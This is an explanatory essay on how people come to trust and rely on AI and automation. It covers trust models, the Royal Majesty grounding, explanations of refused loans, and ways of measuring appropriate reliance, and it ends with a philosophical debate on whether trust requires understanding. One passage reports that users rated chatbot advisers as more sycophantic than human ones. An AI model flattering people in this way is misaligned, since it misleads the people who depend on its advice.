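# Trust, understanding and explanation in people's reliance on AI

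## Trust, reliance and the argument for making AI understandable

People who work with automated systems often have to decide whether to act on the output. A loan officer uses a risk score to approve or refuse a loan, and a ship's officer holds the course based on a position shown on a screen. Psychologists and engineers have studied such decisions since the 1970s, first with industrial controllers and autopilots and more recently with artificial intelligence (AI), usually under the heading of trust in automation. The ideal in this research is that people rely on a machine in situations where it works and hold back where it fails.

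Interpretability research starts from a different problem, which is that many AI models are so complex that even their makers struggle to say why a given input led to a given output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works, and the word is also used for the research that tries to increase it. A common argument for that research, borrowed from the work on trust, is that people would know when to rely on a system if they understood it.

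### What trust is, and how it differs from reliance

Much of the vocabulary of trust in AI comes from studies of people who work together. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control it. This willingness depends on three judgments about the other party: its ability (skill in the domain at hand), its benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting it) and its integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest and still use a protégé's confided mistake for the good of the company.

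Mayer and his co-authors also distinguished trust from predictability, cooperation and risk-taking. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that does not make employees more willing to bring it to him. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. In the Mayer model, a person takes a risk only when their trust outweighs the danger they see in the situation. The question "Do you trust them?" also needs to specify what they are being trusted to do.

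Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They base trust in a machine on what it does and has done (performance), how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Purpose replaces benevolence because a machine has no intentions except those its designers put into it. Some dispute whether that is enough for the word "trust" to apply.

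Earlier writers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the act itself. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, an operator who has seen an automatic pump controller hold the flow steady all week (belief) may feel that it will go on doing so (attitude), plan to leave the next batch to it (intention), and switch it on when the time comes (behaviour). In this framework, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system.

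Factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on automation. The operator may trust the controller and still work the pump by hand because setting up the automation takes longer than the job. Workload and self-confidence matter too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Behaviour also affects trust. An operator who never switches the controller on gets little evidence that it works, so a small difference in initial trust can leave one person using a machine all day and another never using it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do.

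Two more terms, reliability and trustworthiness, describe the system rather than the user. Reliability is how often a system is right, or does what it should, in a given kind of case. The kind of case matters because a system can be excellent in one and useless in another. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, of a system or of those who run it, that make the system deserve trust. Reliability is usually one of these properties, but a lender whose model reliably predicts defaults has still not earned applicants' trust if it lies to them about how it uses their data.

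### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, in which people follow automation when they should not and fail to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without considering the effects on the people left in it, and they thought abuse encouraged both misuse and disuse.

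The best-known case of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. It left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people aboard, and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island at about 10:25 the next evening. It was some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable. About 52 minutes out of port, the satellite positioning receiver lost its connection to the antenna and switched to dead reckoning, which calculates position from speed and heading alone, without accounting for wind or current. The only signs were a one-second beep and two tiny abbreviations on the receiver's screen, in the chart room behind the officers' console. Nothing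 visibly changed on the console, as the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the autopilot's manufacturer points out, and the map still showed the ship on its planned track.

The officers did make checks of a kind. They plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. They also seem to have counted on an alarm that had sounded when the satellite data broke up on earlier occasions. This alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and went off when the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, from the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed and the alarm could not sound. A separate radio navigation system on board would have shown the discrepancy, had anyone compared the two with care. The lookouts reported lights that should not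 have been there, and the second officer did nothing. The NTSB put overreliance first in its statement of probable cause, but poor training and poor design stand beside it, and so does that officer's failure to act. (He had also told the master that he had seen a buoy which he had not seen.)

After three and a half years of good service from the receiver, the crew had reason to trust it. Their mistake was in their mental model, the working picture of a system's behaviour that a person uses to predict what it will do. Their model seems to have included a rule that bad satellite data sets off the alarm, which had held every time that they knew of until this one. Because people use mental models to make predictions, the models can be studied fairly directly. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, recommends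 asking people to predict what an AI will decide and interviewing them afterwards.

Lee and See illustrate disuse with the paper mills in a 1988 book by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, where some operators rejected automatic controllers. One man had run a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. After computerisation he told Zuboff, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of the book, reports that pulp-mill workers wondered what the symbols on their screens really meant and what pressing a button did. The mills also had cases of misuse. According to another review, The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some operators came to depend on the computer so fully that they could not recognise a fault on the factory floor unless it showed up on the screen. Advice to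 trust the computer more would have helped the boilerman but harmed these operators. Lee and See advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Three explanations of a refused loan

In research on AI, an explanation is information that a person receives about why a system gave an output. Explanations of the same refused loan, for example, can take very different forms.

The applicant comes from German Credit, a widely used collection of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used this data to train a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. The model gave the applicant a 70% probability of being a bad risk, above the 25% cut-off for refusal.

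The most common explanation is a list of the features that most influenced the prediction. A method called SHAP produces this list by scoring each feature on how far it moved the prediction, averaged over all possible combinations of features. For this applicant, the top three were the length of the loan, the balance in the checking account and the credit history. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an invented example with scores, where negative numbers count towards refusal: a credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an income of $28,000 −0.25, existing debt of $10,000 −0.15 and length of employment +0.10. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), neither loan officers nor applicants read lists like this, so a fast-growing line of research uses language models to turn them into prose.

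Van den Bulck and colleagues did that for the German applicant. Their prompt contained the three features with their SHAP scores, the applicant's details and the corresponding figures for applicants the forest had accepted. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced something like a considerate letter from a bank. It included the 70% risk and listed the length of the loan as the main obstacle, at 48 months against an average of around 18 among approved applicants. The second obstacle was the checking account, which had a balance between 0 and 200 marks. The applicant's credit history had counted in their favour.

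Some researchers look beyond a model's inputs and outputs and describe what happens inside it. For a random forest, that would mean following the trees. This is harder when a lender lets a language model decide on an application. Such a model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers, and describing its internal workings would mean identifying which numbers carried which information and which affected the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) took this approach to mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave language models pairs of invented applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans. Approval rates were the same for both groups. But inside the main model they tested, the difference between the groups grew from layer to layer, and injecting that difference into the middle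 layers could reverse decisions. An applicant who saw only the decisions, or a list of financial features, would not have learned about this difference.

Work of this kind can also show where in a model an attribute such as race has an effect. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), a language model responded to race mainly in its last few layers when asked to approve or deny loans, but also in very early layers when asked to set an interest rate. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) turns a model's internal activity into a score that a loan officer could read. A note that called an applicant high-risk because she was a single mother with irregular income scored 0.41 for biased language, and a note that mentioned only income and debt ratio scored 0.25.

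All these explanations raise the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. The letter to the German applicant could be unfaithful because the language model misreports the SHAP scores or because the scores misdescribe the forest. Van den Bulck and colleagues test for misreporting and assume the scores are correct. It also matters what information the language model was given. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes a language model that translates scores it has received from one that has to infer which features mattered to the credit model, though either could write the applicant an equally fluent letter.

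These distinctions have some practical importance in European law. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people subject to certain high-risk decisions, such as credit scoring, obtain a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not prescribe a method of explanation.

### The argument in five premises

None of this yet says why an explanation should help anyone decide whether to rely on the model. Part of the answer goes back to Lee and See's advice to designers. To bring trust into line with what a machine can do, they recommended showing operators its past performance, and they also recommended simplifying its algorithms, revealing its intermediate results and teaching operators the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Mueller and colleagues made a similar case for explainable AI, meaning systems that supply explanations along with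 their outputs. Decision makers should come to understand how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it, and should be persuaded only as a consequence. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People should follow a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.
2. Understanding the system helps them tell which is which.
3. Explanations give them that understanding.
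4. The explanations are true of the system.
5. The understanding lasts as the system and its uses change.

Therefore explainable AI supports reliable reliance, that is, reliance that goes on tracking whether the system is right.

Premise 1 sets a standard for how people behave in each case, not for how they feel about the machine. A loan officer who accepts every score from a model that is right nine times in ten fails the standard in one case out of ten. An officer who refuses on principle to look at the scores may fail it far more often. How to measure people's success across many cases is a separate technical question.

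According to premise 2, people can sort a system's good outputs from its bad ones better if they know something about how it reaches them than if they have only the outputs and a track record. The *Royal Majesty* is a good example. An officer who knew that the alarm compared two positions, and that both could come from dead reckoning, would have known that its silence did not prove the positions were right. The premise does not require complete understanding, and Lee and See thought that trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical. They called automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" if people can judge well when to trust it. The algorithms that perform best may be very hard to follow, so they thought a simpler and less capable machine could serve its users better in some circumstances.

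Premise 3 is that an explanation changes the reader's mental model of the AI. Even if premise 2 is right about how useful understanding is, a list of scores or a well-written letter could fail to convey any. If premise 3 holds, a loan officer who reads that a 48-month term counted most against one applicant should be better able to predict how the model will treat the next long loan, and to notice when a long term is a bad guide.

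Premise 4 demands that the explanation be faithful to the model. It concerns only the explanation and the model, no longer the reader. If the letter gives the loan officer a clear and memorable rule that the forest does not follow, the officer will understand the rule but be wrong about how the forest decides.

Premise 5 requires understanding to last. The loan officer has to remember what the explanations taught, and it has to stay correct after the lender retrains the model, or starts using it for small businesses after training it on households. Understanding can go out of date much faster than that. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers understood their receiver well enough only while it was picking up satellite signals, which on the last voyage was less than an hour.

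## When reliance is appropriate and how it is measured

Premise 1, that people should follow a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, is hard to dispute but difficult to apply, because people using a system do not know at the time which of its outputs are wrong. A loan officer learns of a bad approval months later, when the borrower stops paying, and never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers have therefore tried to define good reliance over a run of cases, but the same person's reliance can be good under one definition and bad under another.

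### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used "calibration" to mean how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a bank has one model that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time, and a loan officer rates her trust in them at 80 and 75 out of 100. She ranks them correctly, but her ratings differ by only 5 points when their accuracy differs by 35. Her average rating is 77.5, the same as the models' average accuracy, so her trust is perfectly calibrated on average even though it is 15 points too high for the weak model and 15 points too low for the strong one.

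Specificity concerns which part of a system a person trusts, and when. Functional specificity is high if trust follows the performance of each function or mode separately. A loan officer might trust a model's scores for salaried applicants but doubt its scores for the self-employed. Temporal specificity is high if trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. The trust of the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had very little temporal specificity, because it reflected years of good service and did not change when the receiver lost its antenna.

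Lee and See thought that all of these together could reduce misuse and disuse. Calibration is the easiest to achieve by accident and also the easiest to check, since checking it takes only an average level of trust and an average level of performance.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Two people use it, and for each question they either accept its answer or give the opposite one. User A accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 76 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. Both accept 80 answers, the same number the AI gets right, so both seem to rely on it as much as its reliability warrants.

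Their scores are very different. There are only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. User A scores 64 + 4 = 68, and user B scores 76 + 16 = 92. Someone who accepted every answer without reading the questions would score 80.

User A accepts four in five of the right answers and four in five of the wrong ones. If a person accepts a share *f* of the answers regardless of whether they are right, the expected score is 80*f* + 20(1 − *f*), or 20 + 60*f*. The score is 68 at *f* = 0.8 and rises to 80 at *f* = 1. So people who cannot tell this AI's good answers from its bad ones should accept all of them rather than match their reliance to its reliability.

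User B scores higher than the AI because most of the answers they reject are wrong. Compared with accepting every answer, rejecting a wrong answer gains a point and rejecting a right one loses a point. User B gains 16 points and loses 4, while user A gains 4 and loses 16. Beating the AI gets harder as it improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. If the AI were right on 98 questions and wrong on two, a perfect judge would gain only two points, and someone who caught both errors but also rejected three right answers would score lower than someone who accepted everything.

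### Comparing the AI's answer with one's own

The example does not include what the users would have answered without the AI. User B may have accepted an answer because the AI changed her mind or because she already agreed with it, and only the first of these tells us much about her reliance. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer each question alone, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them revise. They then calculate two ratios:

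- Relative AI reliance looks at the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance looks at the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept their own answer.

In a hypothetical example, two loan officers, Ines and Paul, judge the same 100 applications and give the same first answers. Alone, each officer gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. The officers and the AI are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, where the AI is right in 20 and the officers in 10.

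Paul sides with the AI in all 30 disagreements, so his relative AI reliance is 100% and his relative self-reliance is zero. Ines sides with the AI in 20 of them, and the AI is right in 15 of those. She keeps her own answer in the other 10 and is right in five. Her relative AI reliance is therefore 75% (15 of 20) and her relative self-reliance is 50% (5 of 10). Both officers make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the AI alone.

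The ratios show a difference that the final scores hide, but they don't show how well either officer could have done. A perfect result would be 100% on both ratios, but no one may be able to achieve that if nothing in the applications distinguishes the AI's mistakes from its successes.

### How often people follow the AI, and in which cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examine what is achievable in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They begin with a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting a wrong answer, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

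A person's mistakes can be mostly overreliance even when relying less on the AI would lower their score. In the yes-or-no example, someone who accepted nine in ten of the AI's answers at random would accept 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones, and would score 74 out of 100. Of the 26 mistakes, 18 would be overreliance. But if this person became more sceptical and still could not tell right answers from wrong ones, the score would fall further.

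To get around this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the human's own answer and the AI's answer. This person knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases and chooses the one with the better expected result. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the human's. The baseline is the score from always using the human's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is higher. For Ines and Paul, that is the AI's 80. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's expected score. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by deciding case by case whether to use the officer's answer or the AI's.

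The size of that gap depends on the clues available. Suppose that the only useful clue in the 30 disagreements is whether the applicant is salaried or self-employed. The AI is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements over salaried applicants and in three of the 10 over self-employed applicants. The ideal decision-maker would side with the AI on salaried applicants and with the officer on self-employed ones, and would score 60 + 17 + 7 = 84.

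Ines and Paul both score four points below the benchmark. People can fall short by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two kinds of error by calculating the best score an ideal decision-maker could get if they had to follow the AI as often as the person did. The drop from the benchmark to that score is the reliance loss. Any further drop to the person's actual score is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, but points are simpler here.

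| | Ines | Paul | Ideal decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI in a disagreement | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Switches to correct advice | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Keeps own correct answer | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 84 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 4 points | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 4 points | 0 | 0 |

Ines follows the AI exactly as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Paul follows it too often. His discrimination loss is zero, but he never tried to judge when the AI was wrong, so his decisions don't show whether he is good at it.

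Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge an AI's accuracy may simply need to see how accurate it is on test cases. People who know its accuracy and still choose badly may instead need better incentives, a clearer display of the information, or an interface that makes them stop and think before they accept an answer. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, they found sources of lost performance in each that the original interpretations had missed.

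They measured losses in points rather than as a distance from the ideal reliance level because reliance doesn't always affect the score. If the person and the AI are both guessing, the person can expect the same score whether they follow the AI 10% or 90% of the time. A researcher who looked only at reliance levels could report a serious failure even though the person lost no points.

Even the ideal decision-maker fails premise 1 as stated. In the loan example, this person sides with the AI three times when it is wrong, overrules it three times when it is right, and accepts the ten wrong answers that the officer and the AI share. No one could have predicted these errors from the applications. So the premise works as an aim over many cases, but it is too strict as a test of a single decision. In a single decision, people can at most be expected to follow the AI when, given the information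 they have, it is more likely than their own judgment to be right.

A footnote in the same paper implies that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer would not change the ideal decision-maker's choice, because it adds no information to them. The benchmark for Ines is therefore 84 with or without an explanation. An explanation could still help Ines because, unlike the ideal decision-maker, she does not already know how the AI performs on every sort of case. It might draw her attention to the applicant's self-employment, or help her learn that the AI does badly on self-employed applicants. But it can only help by improving her use of the evidence, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations do that.

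### What counts as a mistake in an experiment

Researchers can compare a participant's decisions with the best possible response only if the experiment defines one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions do not. In their view, researchers can blame a poor result on a participant's bias only if they gave the participant enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman and Hartline also worked on Guo's framework.

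In a hypothetical experiment, participants see loan applications and an AI's recommendations. The AI is right 80% of the time, but participants are not told this and get no outcome feedback, meaning that they never learn the correct answers. One participant assumes that such systems are right about half the time, so she often overrules the AI. Her score will be poor. She may have reasoned well from a wrong guess about the AI's accuracy, which the researcher withheld, but the researcher might attribute her score to an aversion to algorithms.

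The costs of different mistakes matter as much. The lender in the German loan example refused anyone with more than a 25% chance of being a bad risk. That cut-off makes sense if a bad loan costs three times as much as turning away a good customer. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off should be 50%. A participant who didn't know the costs and assumed they were equal would overrule every refusal between 25% and 50%, and a researcher using the lender's costs would count each of those decisions as an error.

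Withholding the software's accuracy from participants is arguably realistic, because people at work often do not know it either. This realism justifies using the experiment to test how well people perform, but it does not help researchers explain why they performed badly.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for studies published since 2018, got 729 results, and kept only the 22 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Many of the others recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its answer, which don't show whether people were right to follow the AI in a given case. The 22 studies didn't share a definition either, and Raees and Papangelis sorted them into three views of what appropriate reliance is. Two of the views had ten studies each, and the third had two.

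This makes the results hard to combine. Seven of the studies found that the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made things worse, and six found no clear effect. Some of that disagreement could come from the measures. A training course that made Ines behave like Paul would raise her relative AI reliance from 75% to 100%, cut her relative self-reliance from 50% to zero, and leave her score at 80. Three teams that each reported a different one of those numbers could conclude that the same course improved appropriate reliance, worsened it, or had no effect.

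There are also limits to how far the findings apply to workplaces. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most studies had participants give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, as Schemmer's ratios require. A loan officer at a bank, however, may see the AI's score before forming any opinion, and may treat it differently as a result.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

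Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people's reliance on an AI is appropriate. People can trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without checking it, and people who doubt a system may have to use it anyway. Many researchers have still judged reliance by asking people how much they trust an AI, which is much easier than measuring reliance directly.

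Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure complacency, a general tendency to trust automation. When the machine's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of its failures and the less complacent people caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, which in their terms would be better resolution.

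Some of the most direct evidence on AI comes from three investment experiments that the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran with more than 1,250 people and published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes the procedure for a Russian news site. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. Then, with real money at stake, they looked at an investment, provisionally decided how much to put in, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

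In all three experiments, people took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's. One experiment also measured trust with a questionnaire. The less people trusted AI, the more they preferred a human adviser, but lower trust did not predict less use of the AI's advice.

An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023), gives the size of these effects in two experiments of the same kind. In one, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game, and in the other, 578 people played 26 rounds. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average answer in the smaller experiment was 56.78, a slight preference for humans. Reliance was measured as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first decision towards the recommendation. The average weight per round was 0.43, which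 is the weight when someone plans to invest £100, hears a recommendation of £200 and settles on £143. This measure suits investment better than a count of acceptances and rejections, because people can follow advice part of the way.

The poster also reports that people with a strong preference for one kind of adviser did give more weight to that adviser's advice, and the larger experiment reproduced this result. Musso and Kappes still judged that preferences "barely matter" overall. What people said they intended to do with the advice predicted their behaviour better than which adviser they preferred. This fits the chain from attitude to intention to behaviour that Lee and See borrowed from social psychology, since an intention is one step closer to the act. Musso and Kappes also suggest that asking about preferences leads people to compare humans with AI, which they do not do when they have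 a single recommendation in front of them.

According to Antipov, the researchers did not test whether the AI's investment advice was accurate or profitable. Their results therefore cannot show overreliance. If the advice was good, the people who followed it despite disliking AI were right to do so. The experiments do undermine the idea that a sceptical attitude protects people from bad advice.

Another set of investment experiments, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), found an even wider gap between which adviser people choose and whose advice they follow. The 1,176 participants received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often and were more satisfied with them, but when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when people saw how their investments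 were doing along the way. Good advice can lose money over a short period, and the researchers concluded that these interim results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations.

High trust does not guarantee influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. A researcher who used the trust ratings to measure influence would have expected the chatbots to have the larger effect. Similar group results could still hide individuals whom the advice moved in opposite directions.

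## Whether trust in a machine requires understanding it

Premise 2 is that understanding a system helps people tell its good outputs from its bad ones. Many people who work on AI go further, believing that nobody should trust a system without understanding how it works. Shen (2022) disagrees with this view and collects statements of it in *Trust in AI*. For example, the US standards agency NIST has written that explainability is necessary for determining whether an AI system is trustworthy, and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening up algorithms "a necessary first step". Even if Shen is right, Premise 2 could still be true, because understanding can help without being necessary. But if people can rely on a machine just as well without understanding it, trust is a much weaker reason for making AI explainable.

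Some philosophers would stop the argument earlier. In their view, machines are not the kind of thing that anyone can trust.

### Goodwill, ropes and the word "trust"

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier held that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, which differs from relying on their habits or fears. For example, the philosopher Immanuel Kant was so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) gives another example, a burglar whose plan relies on a woman keeping to her usual routine.

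*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that it is a mistake to call today's AI trustworthy. People can have confidence in an AI, believe that it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. That is enough for trust on what Ryan calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction that the other party will perform, but Ryan considers this mere reliance. Other accounts also require the trusted party to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment for which others can hold it responsible. Today's AI has no feelings towards its users and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy is convenient for companies. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, the manufacturer should answer for it, and saying that the car broke someone's trust makes that easier to forget.

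The contrary view is that trust does not always involve a judgment about someone's motives. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind of trust in which people rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first. On a pavement, the same person walks along thinking about something else. Nguyen says that the person trusts the ground only in the second case, which is why a sudden collapse feels like a betrayal. Climbers trust their ropes in the same way. It would be odd to say that they really trust the manufacturer, because the safety of an old rope depends on how people have treated it since it left the factory.

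Alberto Giubilini, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, has the opposite intuition about ropes. He borrows the philosopher Richard Holton's case of a climber who can either grab a rope or take a companion's hand. The two may be equally reliable, but Giubilini thinks that only the companion could let the climber down in the moral sense. Nguyen never claimed that ropes deserve moral criticism, and so could accept much of this. The disagreement is largely about how many attitudes the word "trust" covers. *Caveat usor* (2023) says that it covers a cluster of attitudes, only some of which require the trusted party to be a person. Ordinary usage seems to fit this view. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report a study, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, in which people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

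Ryan's worry about responsibility still applies even if he is wrong about the word "trust". One way to take it into account is to treat trustworthiness as a property of a whole network of people and machines, as Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses "trust" broadly for AI but accepts the critics' warning that the word encourages people to treat software as human.

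None of these accounts requires people to know how the trusted party works inside. Baier thought reasonable trust needed good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. People fall asleep on trains next to strangers without knowing anything about their brains, but they have a lifetime's experience of how strangers on trains behave. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new machine. Nguyen's account also shows why good grounds matter, because someone who has stopped questioning a machine has also stopped looking for its mistakes.

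### Trusting a machine to do something in particular

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust without requiring goodwill. A person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to a particular contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any behaviour the person counts on, written down or not. A loan officer might trust a model to predict defaults but not to treat men and women equally, or trust it for applicants like those in its training data but not others. Trust also requires risk. Someone who already knows the answer to a question does not depend on the AI's answer, so Jacovi and colleagues doubt that experiments with trivial tasks measure trust.

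The contract can be more subtle than "be accurate". Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no model that is right only half the time but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it judges loan applicants, and is right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones. A loan officer who knew this could accept its answers on salaried applicants, reverse them on self-employed ones, and get 90 out of 100 right. Jacovi and colleagues credit an explanation with revealing the pattern, but a table of past results by type of employment would have revealed it too, without explaining how the model worked.

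On one account, trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a hospital replaced a good diagnostic model with a bad one and the doctors' trust did not change, then something else was causing that trust, such as an attractive screen design. Good models often come with attractive screens, because both cost money, so unwarranted trust can do no harm for years. Researchers could test for it by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The size of the change would show how much of the trust was warranted.

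Warranted trust has two sources. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a doctor supports a diagnosis by citing respected studies. The user has to understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match the user's prior ideas of good reasoning. A patient who cannot read a scan cannot gain intrinsic trust in a scan-reading model, however simple the model is. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires the tests to be trustworthy as well as the model. The test cases must be correctly labelled and resemble the cases the model will be used on, the world must not change much between testing and use, and the score must measure what the user cares about.

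The view that Shen attacks amounts to saying that extrinsic trust is never enough.

### Evidence about performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identify three bases of trust in a machine, which are performance, process and purpose. Performance is the basis of extrinsic trust and process is the basis of intrinsic trust, but purpose, the reason the designers built the machine, belongs to neither.

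The obvious evidence about performance is a record of outcomes. A bank can test a credit model on old loans when it knows whether they were repaid, and keep comparing predictions with repayments once the model is in use. Evidence about process includes the model's design and training data as well as its internal workings. Some designs guarantee that the order in which a clerk enters the data cannot affect the result, so nobody needs to test that. Evidence about purpose mostly concerns what the designers intended, whom they expected to use the system and who profits from it. A model built to rank customers by profitability may be excellent at that but a poor guide to which of them can afford a loan.

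Lee and See point out that people use each kind of evidence to infer the others. An operator who sees a controller handle unusual conditions well may infer that its algorithm is sound, and one who knows what the designers intended can guess what the algorithm does. Trust weakens when these inferences conflict, and it tends to be volatile when it rests on only one kind of evidence. Research on close relationships suggests that trust based on a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour, and Lee and See think something similar may be true of trust in machines.

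People may distrust a machine even if it performs well. Everett and colleagues report that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral, even though such weapons could turn out to be more efficient than soldiers. This is a reason to consider a machine's purpose as well as its performance, but it does not support the idea that users must understand how it works.

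### The case against requiring understanding

The argument against requiring understanding has four steps. People need trust mainly where they cannot fully understand what they depend on. Relying on a system is justified when there is good evidence that it will be right in the case at hand. Tests and past results can provide that evidence without any explanation of how the system works. Finally, such an explanation would still need tests to provide that evidence.

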